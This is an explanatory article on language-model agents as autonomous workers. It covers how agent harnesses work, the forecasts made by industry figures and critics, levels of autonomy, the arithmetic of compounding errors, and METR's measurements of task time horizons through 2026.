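# Language-model agents as autonomous workers: the expectation and the evidence

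## What is expected of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, repeatedly chooses actions and receives their results until it stops or is stopped. Besides answering questions about an invoice, as a chatbot can, an agent can open the invoice, compare it with the order, write to the person who placed the order and enter the payment. Since at least 2022, researchers and company executives have predicted that agents will eventually do any task a person does at a computer, with less and less supervision, alongside people and other agents, and well enough that someone would pay for the output. Other researchers expect agents to spread just as widely but remain tools that people direct.

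### How an agent works

The model itself only reads text, and often images, and produces a continuation. It keeps nothing from one call to the next. Everything else comes from the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory, instructions and stopping rules. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

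The model and the harness run in a loop. The history begins as h₀, the text containing the instructions and the task. At each step t, the model reads the history so far, hₜ, and writes an action, aₜ. The harness carries out the action and adds both the action and its result, the observation oₜ, to the history to form hₜ₊₁. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of an action, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money. In *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call such a record a state-action-observation trajectory. In their account, agents are now trained on these trajectories instead of the instruction-response pairs used to train chatbots.

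Most actions are tool calls. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a program, such as a database search, and gives its inputs, such as an order number. The model only writes the request, and the harness runs the program and returns the result as more text.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and long jobs exceed that limit, so agents need ways to retain information. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three approaches: further training, which changes the model itself; long or compressed contexts; and explicit stores that the harness manages. Zhang and colleagues most emphasize a persistent workspace of files, programs and logs, together with "skills", which are stored procedures that an agent can reuse on similar jobs.

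Suppose a firm asks an agent to reconcile a furniture supplier's invoice with the firm's records, resolve any discrepancy and file the result. The harness assembles a prompt from the request, the firm's standing rules and descriptions of the tools. The model first calls a tool to open the invoice, which lists 40 chairs at $120 each, or $4,800 in total. It then fetches the purchase order, which lists 36 chairs for $4,320. The agent could report a $480 overcharge and stop. If it also checks the warehouse log, it finds that 40 chairs arrived, so either the supplier sent four chairs that nobody ordered, or someone enlarged the order without recording the change.

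The agent can't settle that from the files, so it writes to the office manager who placed the order, and the loop has to pause. When she answers three hours later, the harness must restore what the agent had found, either by feeding the whole history back to the model or by using a note the agent saved before the pause. She says she added four chairs by phone. The firm's rules require a written amendment and the agent has no permission to alter orders, so it asks her to enter one and waits again. The accounting program is old and has no connection for other software, so the agent has to rely on computer use, which means operating the program through its screen, keyboard and mouse, as a person does. It enters the invoice, then reopens the saved entry to check the amount before reporting that the job is finished.

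Any of these steps can fail. Zhang and colleagues describe early agents as fragile because a badly formatted action, a missing observation, a failed tool call or an unrepaired error midway could make the whole run fail. The harness also affects the outcome. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard harness and 99.9% under one that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. A test result therefore measures a model and its harness together, and a firm that buys the model but builds a poorer harness should expect worse results.

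### Five claims in one expectation

The expectation that language-model agents will be autonomous workers combines the claims that they can do many kinds of work, act on their own, operate software, coordinate with others, and produce work that people will pay for. Each claim needs its own test, because evidence for one may not bear on another.

Breadth means the full range of tasks that people do at a computer. To show that agents have it, a researcher would have to sample tasks from the actual work of office workers, engineers, designers and clerks, and find that agents succeed across the sample. Tasks that a program can score are easier to collect, but they overrepresent programming, so an agent that does well on them may still fail at other work, such as reading a scanned delivery note.

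Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does between human interventions. An agent would be as autonomous as claimed if it could take a goal, stated as it would be to a competent new colleague, and finish the work with no more checking than that colleague would get. Asking questions does not in itself count against the agent. The office manager held a fact that appeared in no record, so any good clerk would have written to her. It would count against the agent if she had to notice that it had stalled or explain to it what a purchase order is.

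Agents are expected to use the programs people already use, through the same screens. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI presents Astra as a model that works in browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs without a purpose-built connection to each. Success would mean handling an unfamiliar program about as quickly and accurately as a person who knows the job. An agent could have this skill without the others, or the others without this one. For example, an agent with direct access to the accounting database could process invoices without using a screen, while an agent that operates the accounting program flawlessly could still post the wrong amount.

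Coordination covers work with people and with other agents. The agent must recognise when someone else has information it lacks, ask a question that person can answer, act on the reply and tell others what it has changed. In a multi-agent system, where several agents share a task and exchange messages or files, the group must also achieve something a single agent with the same budget would not. Most tests give one agent one task and all the information it needs, so their scores do not measure coordination.

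Paid output is perhaps the easiest of the claims to misjudge. It requires that someone be willing to pay for the result after counting the cost of checking it. Suppose a clerk needs 12 minutes to reconcile an invoice and 5 minutes to check an agent's version. If a quarter of the agent's versions are wrong and the clerk has to redo them, the average invoice takes 5 + 0.25 × 12 = 8 minutes, which saves a third of the clerk's time before counting the cost of the agent. If more than about 58% are wrong, the firm loses time by using the agent. Autonomy is neither necessary nor sufficient for paid output. A person may correct every draft and still save time overall, and an agent may work unsupervised for a week on something nobody wants.

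### Who stated the expectation, and in what words

In an April 2022 blog post about an image generator, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that one could imagine an "AI office worker" that takes requests in natural language. The following year Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind cofounder then running the start-up Inflection AI, proposed testing whether an AI system could turn $100,000 into $1 million by researching a product, planning an online business, finding a manufacturer and selling the goods. He wanted to measure what he called artificial capable intelligence, which Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* describes as programs that set goals and achieve complex tasks with minimal human intervention. He expected a system to pass within two years, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023).

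His test measures autonomy and paid output, along with some coordination, since a manufacturer has to agree to terms. It measures breadth poorly. The result also depends a good deal on luck, since most competent people would fail to multiply $100,000 by ten, and one success could come from a product that happened to catch on.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. He expected chatbots to develop into something like this, which a company could take on much as it hires a new employee who works from home. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes him as expecting "something that looks more like an agent, like a coworker" by 2027. He expected part of the gain to come from "unhobbling", the removal of handicaps that keep a capable model from being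 useful. Models would get contexts long enough to absorb what a new employee learns in the first weeks, more computation to think before answering, and full access to a computer. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's case for such an early date rested on assumptions that needed further scrutiny. Later scenarios, including AI 2027, gave more detailed dates for a similar path.

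OpenAI comes close to describing the whole expectation in its Charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition includes breadth, autonomy and economic value, but leaves open how the systems would operate software or work with anyone else. "Most" might also mean most tasks, most jobs or most of the wage bill.

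In July 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had an internal scale of five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the definitions from a document that Bloomberg had obtained. Agents are "systems that can take actions", and the top level is AI that can do the work of an organization. Quartz adds that an agent could act on a user's behalf for several days. Time reported in January 2025 that Microsoft and OpenAI also had a financial definition of AGI. Under an unpublished agreement, AGI would reportedly arrive when a system could generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, which were $100 billion at the time. This definition includes paid output but none of the other four claims.

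Altman made his best-known statement the same month, writing in the post *Reflections* that the first agents might "join the workforce" during 2025 and make a real difference to what companies produce. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on, called agents "the new digital workforce" in a speech that Fortune (2025) reported. A month after *Reflections*, Altman was more specific and more modest in *Three Observations*. He imagined a software agent that could eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of human supervision and would be surprisingly bad at some things. The value would come from having a thousand or a million such junior coworkers in every field of knowledge work.

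At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back in a few years might date the creation of AGI to about that time, and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Business Standard points out that OpenAI's launch materials make no such formal claim. OpenAI did publish a score of 41.4% for Astra on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows, but the score is hard to relate to the work-based definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter without knowing how well people do on the same workflows. Days earlier, Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.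 His April statement of the company's aims, *Our principles* (2026), repeats the mission to make AGI benefit everyone but omits the Charter's definition.

Most of these speakers had products or chips to sell, which is a reason to ask for evidence but not to think they are wrong.

### Agents as tools under human direction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay. They consider AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which changed most kinds of work over decades. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this is possible without drastic policy or a technical breakthrough.

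Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and monitoring how they do it. People can keep this kind of control without watching each step. In the invoice case, the firm might let the agent read orders but not change them, cap the payments it can release, have a clerk audit one entry in twenty, and keep a way to reverse whatever the agent files. Engineers have long built machinery and computer networks on such principles. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a commercial reason for the arrangement to last, because a poorly controlled system makes too many costly errors to be good business. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products around those methods and reorganising firms to use the products.

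On this view, agents could have very broad uses, operate any program and produce work that earns a great deal of money. They would still be tools, with the paid output belonging to the person or firm using them, and they would gain autonomy only where experience had shown it to be safe and worthwhile. High test scores alone cannot refute this view, because it is partly about what organisations will choose to do. It would be weakened if firms stopped using reviewers in work where mistakes are expensive because the reviewers no longer improved anything. Evidence that models kept improving while the need for supervision stayed about the same would support it.

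The two sides expect similar agents in the near future. The junior coworker Altman describes needs plenty of direction, and OpenAI has written that "a key long-term role for people will be deciding what is worth doing". They disagree about whether people will still have much to do between setting a goal and accepting the result once the models improve.

### Scales of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, ranks agents by the role left to the human user. The five roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

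As an operator, the clerk reconciles the invoice and calls on the agent for single steps, such as finding the purchase order. As a collaborator, the clerk shares the planning and the work with the agent, and either can take over from the other. As a consultant, the clerk leaves the work to the agent, which leads and asks the clerk for knowledge or preferences, such as whether the firm usually keeps surplus deliveries. As an approver, the clerk hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, such as releasing $4,800. As an observer, the clerk can only read the log and switch the agent off.

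OpenAI's ladder does not measure autonomy in the sense used by Feng and his coauthors. Axios noted that it resembles the schemes that rank self-driving vehicles, but that its levels do not mention AI acting on its own initiative, without human direction. A long running time does not establish autonomy in this sense either, because an agent that runs for three days but needs approval every hour has less of it than one that finishes a ten-minute job alone.

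Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, which a developer can make separately from how capable the agent is. The same model could serve the clerk in any of the five roles; the harness determines which actions need confirmation and whether the agent may pause to ask. Shivam, in *AI in 2026*, gives the example of an agent that finds a flight, fills in the passenger's details and completes the booking after the user approves, though it may be able to do so without approval. Astra's designers made another such choice. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI says the model fills routine gaps from context and asks when a missing detail could materially affect the outcome.

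Capability still limits which choices are sensible. If a developer removes every confirmation from a weak agent, it will make its mistakes unobserved. Feng and his coauthors therefore suggest measuring how little user involvement an agent needs to reach a required level of accuracy. They also propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its abilities and its surroundings. An agent might be certified for the observer level when it sorts incoming invoices and for the approver level when it pays them.

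## Theoretical arguments for and against full autonomy

A firm that leaves an agent unsupervised needs it to complete the whole job correctly. The best-known theoretical objection to full autonomy is that even a small error rate makes this unlikely on a long job. Optimists reply that agents can correct their own mistakes, and that small gains in accuracy let them complete much longer jobs.

### Compounding errors and recovery

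Suppose a job has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p regardless of what came before, and one wrong step ruins the job. The agent then finishes the job with probability pⁿ. If it gets 99% of steps right, it finishes a 100-step job with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 attempts. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this reasoning to language models in a 2023 debate, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

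*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the same formula for job length, which gives a more encouraging picture. An agent with per-step accuracy p has a success rate of s on jobs of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% success rate, the job can be 69 steps long if accuracy is 99%, and 693 steps long if it is 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy, which would be hard to detect in a short test, therefore lets the agent handle jobs ten times as long at the same success rate.

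If the agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors before they do harm, an unrepaired error occurs at each step with probability (1 − p)(1 − c), and the whole job succeeds with probability [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ. If the agent repairs nine errors in ten, its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

| Share of errors repaired (99% step accuracy) | 100 steps succeed | 1,000 steps succeed |
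|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 40% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 75% | 78% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |

The nine-in-ten figure is only an illustration. *SIMMER* (2026) gives some idea of how well current models do, by testing plans that they write for a program to execute. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed and revised their finished plans, failures fell by more than 40%, though weaker models improved little or got worse. Simulating the consequences of each action beforehand worked better, cutting immediate failures by 73–80% and latent ones by 69–72%. These are reductions in failures per plan, so they correspond only loosely to c, but they suggest that current models fall in the middle rows of the table.

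The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors at different steps are independent. An agent that does 99 jobs in 100 perfectly and gets every step wrong in the other also averages 99% accuracy per step, but it finishes 99% of its 100-step jobs, compared with 37% if errors were independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law. The findings it reviews suggest that runs either go well or fail badly, for reasons that researchers cannot yet predict.

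Recovery depends on the agent noticing the error, being able to undo the damage, and introducing few new mistakes while checking. An agent that reopens a saved invoice will notice a mistyped amount, but not that it should have asked why the supplier sent four extra chairs. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), human annotators labelled every step of 2,620 agent runs and marked the first mistake in each. Invalid actions were the most common errors, but they mostly followed from an earlier mistake, usually in reasoning or planning. Six leading models, used as judges, failed to locate these first mistakes reliably. The repair rate may therefore be lowest for the errors that do the most harm.

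### A constant rate of failure

The steps in real work are hard to count because people divide the same task into different numbers of steps. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used human working time instead. His data came from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that estimates each agent's time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate.

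Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human minutes. If that rate, called the hazard, is λ, the probability of surviving t minutes is S(t) = e^(−λt). The 50% horizon h is the length at which S(h) = ½, so λ = ln(2)/h and

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The agent has a half-life, meaning that its chance of success halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. If it has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task, it has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. If h is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, the longest task it can complete with success rate q is h × log₂(1/q), which is 0.32h at 80% and 0.0145h at 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about seven minutes.

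Ord's explanation is that a long task contains many subtasks and the agent must succeed at all of them. He also takes the good fit of the constant-hazard model as a sign that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. That inference is weaker, because an agent that repaired a fixed share of its errors would also have a constant but lower hazard.

METR's estimates of the 80% time horizon for two Claude models are shorter than a constant hazard predicts from their 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR originally estimated 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, whereas the prediction at 80% is 93 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, so the predicted 80% horizon is at least 5 hours 9 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes.

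The estimates for any one model are noisy. A METR staff note (2026) puts the lower end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 1 hour 49 minutes. From that value, the formula would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to the measured 27. But the gap between prediction and measurement appears in older models too. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant hazard implies a factor of 3.1.

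### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

Differences in difficulty can produce this gap even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose that half the tasks of any given length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Its average success rate is

S(t) = ½ × 2^(−t/16) + ½ × 2^(−t/0.5), with t in hours.

The agent's average success rate falls to 80% on tasks of about 21 minutes, to 50% at about 111 minutes, and to 35% at eight hours. If every task had the same constant risk of failure per minute, and the 50% horizon were unchanged, the rate would be 80% at 36 minutes and 5% at eight hours. Hard tasks make the average drop sooner, and easy tasks slow its decline later.

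Repeated attempts suggest that real tasks do differ in this way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steeply for longer ones. When an agent attempted the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. An employer might therefore gain more from learning which tasks an agent can do than from letting it retry the ones it fails.

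Researchers disagree about how much the spread in difficulty matters. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. METR researchers replied that their curve is fitted to easy and hard tasks together, so it reflects most of the spread. For one recent model, apparently Opus 4.5, they put the 80% horizon at 42 minutes, while Moss calculated about 5 minutes. They also pointed out that many of the human completion times are estimates, and that errors in those estimates can look like differences in difficulty.

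In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandons his assumption of a constant hazard rate. He accepts a reanalysis based on the Weibull curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k), where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t and h is the 50% horizon. The hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task proceeds when k is below 1. The estimated k is about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, much closer to the measurements than the 93 minutes predicted by a constant hazard.

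A falling hazard would support the case for autonomy, because an agent that had worked well for six hours would be safer to leave alone than one that had just started. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the horizon curve cannot establish that the hazard falls, because mixtures of tasks with constant or rising hazards can produce the same curve.

Zhao instead compares repeated runs. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a comparable two-hour task, however much difficulty varies. For most recent models the double success is more common, which suggests that lengthening a task lowers the chance of success more than repeating it does. Zhao finds no clearly falling hazard in any of the main analyses, and some evidence of a rising one for five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the evidence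 of a rising hazard disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed completing. Even if the effect is real, it might occur because longer tasks are disproportionately hard, not because models deteriorate during a run.

The choice of curve matters for work that needs 99% reliability. The Weibull curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, but Ord reports that their 99% horizons (the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time) differ by a factor of 20.

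### Errors during long execution

Researchers can see a model's performance deteriorate if they score every step. Sinha and colleagues built a task that is difficult only because it is long. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and the knowledge, so any failure was one of execution.

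All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best model tested this way, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, which fits the arithmetic of compounding. However, accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption that p is constant.

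To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers, inserting errors at a chosen rate, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors a model's history contained, the more new ones it made. Very large models performed well with a long, correct history but still made more errors after a faulty one. A likely reason is that training on text teaches a model to continue patterns, including runs of mistakes.

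Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. It also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single turn at 80% accuracy or better. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while even very large models completed no more than about six without written reasoning. The task is artificial, with one correct path and no credit for noticing and fixing a mistake, so a high score is necessary but not sufficient for long real jobs.

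Three papers from 2026 support parts of this argument. *Think Fast* finds that leading models working without written reasoning can reliably follow only five or six linked facts. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* divides command-line tasks into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%, but they passed all six segments in only 47% and 16% of runs. The averages come from those same runs, so the result illustrates compounding but doesn't test whether segments fail independently. In *ExeWorldBench*, where models write code for simulated three-dimensional scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell least when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness.

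A closer follow-up to the tampering experiment, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), used a small, older model, Qwen3-8B. The model numbered each entry in a ledger, and Serval then added ten to one of the recorded numbers. The model carried the wrong count forward in all 20 runs. When the harness restated the true count before every message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. But a block of irrelevant text before each step was enough to make the count fail in every run. A harness that stores important values outside the model can therefore prevent some errors from compounding, as long as it does not bury those values in other text. None of these 2026 tests repeats the tampering on a current frontier model, so it is unclear how far such models still follow their own mistakes.

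### Training on tasks that a program can check

Much of the case for longer autonomous work depends on further training, and some kinds of work are easier to train for than others. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scorer rates the attempts, and training makes the better-rated behaviour more likely. This works best when the scorer is cheap to run, quick and hard to game. Software has such a scorer, because a computer can run hundreds of tests on a program in seconds. A negotiation with a supplier may take months to produce a result, and nobody can repeat it a thousand times.

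According to the training-signal argument, agents will improve first at tasks whose results a program can check, and their scores on those tasks will overstate their ability elsewhere. Ord raises this concern about METR's suite, in which every task was scored automatically. David Rein, a METR researcher, largely concedes the point in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. He replies that the training methods may be general, in which case extending them to other work would mostly take commercial effort.

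A more ambitious reply is that the skills themselves transfer. An agent that has learned from programming to divide up a job, notice a failed action and try another approach might do the same in bookkeeping without any training in bookkeeping. If only the training methods transfer, developers need new training tasks and new scorers for each kind of work, so automation will be slower, with agents spreading through the economy one occupation at a time.

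Existing comparisons do not settle the matter. METR's note reports similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. Those figures predate the models of late 2026, and they do not clearly support the training-signal argument, because a program can easily check computer-use results such as whether an agent has saved the right file. Weak vision or a late start by developers could also explain the gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also finds that horizons vary by orders of magnitude between kinds of task. For example, AI systems can quickly find facts in texts that would take a person days to read.

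A developer could test whether coding skill transfers to office work by training one copy of a model further on code alone and leaving another copy unchanged. Both copies would then do office tasks that no program can score, and experts would grade the results without knowing which copy produced them. A clear gain for the first copy would support transfer. Public scores are much harder to interpret, since a model may draft better contracts because its developer paid lawyers to grade thousands of drafts.

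### The parts of a job that stay slow

Even a very reliable agent saves limited time if it does only part of a job. Let a job take one unit of time, and let an agent do a share s of it k times faster. The rest still takes 1 − s and the agent's share now takes s/k, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k).

If an agent does 80% of a job ten times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Ten hours of work then take 2 hours 48 minutes, including two hours for the part the agent doesn't do. Even an infinitely fast agent would make the whole job only five times faster. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law, which describes how much a program gains from extra processors.

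If a person needs an hour to review the agent's share of the ten-hour job, the speedup drops to about 2.6. Waiting can matter even more. In the invoice example, the clerk does 12 minutes of work and waits three hours for the office manager's reply. An agent that does the clerk's part ten times faster saves nearly all of the labour but shortens the total time by only about 6%.

The formula describes a single job with fixed parts done in sequence. A firm can partly avoid the limit by running many jobs at once, so that an agent works on other invoices while the manager is busy, or by redesigning the job to need fewer approvals. Firms also have a strong reason to remove the last human steps. If the agent works ten times as fast as a person, raising its share of the job from 80% to 95% increases the overall speedup from 3.6 times to 6.9, and handing over the remaining 5% increases it to ten. However,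 those last steps may include the checks that keep the agent's errors from compounding.

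## Tests of how long a task agents can finish

The arguments for and against full autonomy both depend on how quickly an agent's success falls as tasks get longer. METR has measured this since early 2025. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls METR's chart of time horizons a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, and many forecasters extrapolate from it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose length as its measure because agents seemed to fail more often at stringing many steps together than from lacking the skill for single steps.

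### From timed people to a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person with the right expertise. Its 2025 paper includes a data-conversion script that took people 56 minutes and a trading program that took them eight hours to speed up. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded, and estimates a time for tasks where it has none.

Agents then attempt the same tasks, several times each, and a program scores every attempt. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If t is the human time for a task, the chance of success is

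P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

The fit finds the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When the task length t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success P is ½, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how sharply P falls each time the task length doubles. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × 2^(−1.386/β).

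The following example uses invented data. Two agents each attempt 50 tasks once, ten at each of five lengths.

| Human time | Agent A solves | Agent B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 30 minutes | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 1 hour | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 hours | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 4 hours | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The best fit for agent A has h = 1 hour and β = 1.01, which gives a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of about 23 minutes. Both are well inside the range of task lengths, so a few lucky or unlucky runs would not change them much.

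Agent B's 50% horizon is about nine hours, although none of the tasks takes longer than four. The curve reaches 50% only beyond the range of the data, so small changes in the data can move the estimate a lot. Solving one more of the four-hour tasks would have raised it to about 19 hours, and solving one fewer would have lowered it to about six. In the same two cases, agent B's 80% horizon would vary much less, from 1.8 to 2.9 hours. METR had the same problem when it measured the strongest models of 2026.

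To estimate the uncertainty, METR randomly resamples its task families, tasks and runs many times, refits the curve each time and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. This range accounts for chance in which tasks were included in the suite, but not for any difference between the suite as a whole and the work an employer has in mind.

A 16-hour horizon refers to 16 hours of human work, which the agent may finish in one hour or in thirty. People often misread the horizon as the time an agent can keep working. Agents also fail some tasks shorter than their horizon. Agent A, whose horizon is one hour, fails one 15-minute task in ten.

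### The series from 2023 to mid-2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170. The first five rows below come from that revision. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's, as quoted in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
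| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes–3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes–12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the January figures do not. METR then gave only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", because it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. In June it said its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

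The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on where the trend line starts. METR estimates that the horizon doubles every 196 days for models since 2019, every 131 days for those since 2023 and every 89 days for those since 2024. At these rates, it grows about 3.6 times, 7 times and 17 times a year. A forecast starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes would reach about 19 hours a year later at the slowest rate and more than 90 hours at the fastest.

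The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. On METR's older suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. When METR changed the suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had also moved to a new evaluation system, Inspect, but that accounted for little of the change. On identical tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes under the old system and 270 minutes under the new one.

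The flat stretch in difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes of human time is a reason to distrust comparisons between distant parts of the series. A model can go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth during 2023 and 2024 was easier to achieve for this reason, but the rise since early 2025 was not, because every leading model had by then passed the flat stretch. Their result weakens the case for a single steady exponential, but it does not suggest that progress has been slowing.

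By spring 2026 the suite had too few tasks that the best models failed. Most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and people had been timed on only five of those. Lee notes that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so little in the suite could show the upper limit of its ability. He quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

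In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026, and thought that METR's evaluation team might struggle to build software tasks long enough to test this. The writer cited agents that had already built a browser or a C compiler to a tight specification, work that would take a person weeks or months.

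### The update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, tests publicly available models on abilities that could speed up AI research and development. METR's time horizon update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

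According to press reports, the longest horizon is about a working week and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If those figures are right, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, which is between METR's January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. The staff member's guess about 24-hour tasks would also have come true early. Comparing a working week with Mythos Preview's 16 hours would not give a reliable growth rate, because the 16-hour figure is a lower bound and the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

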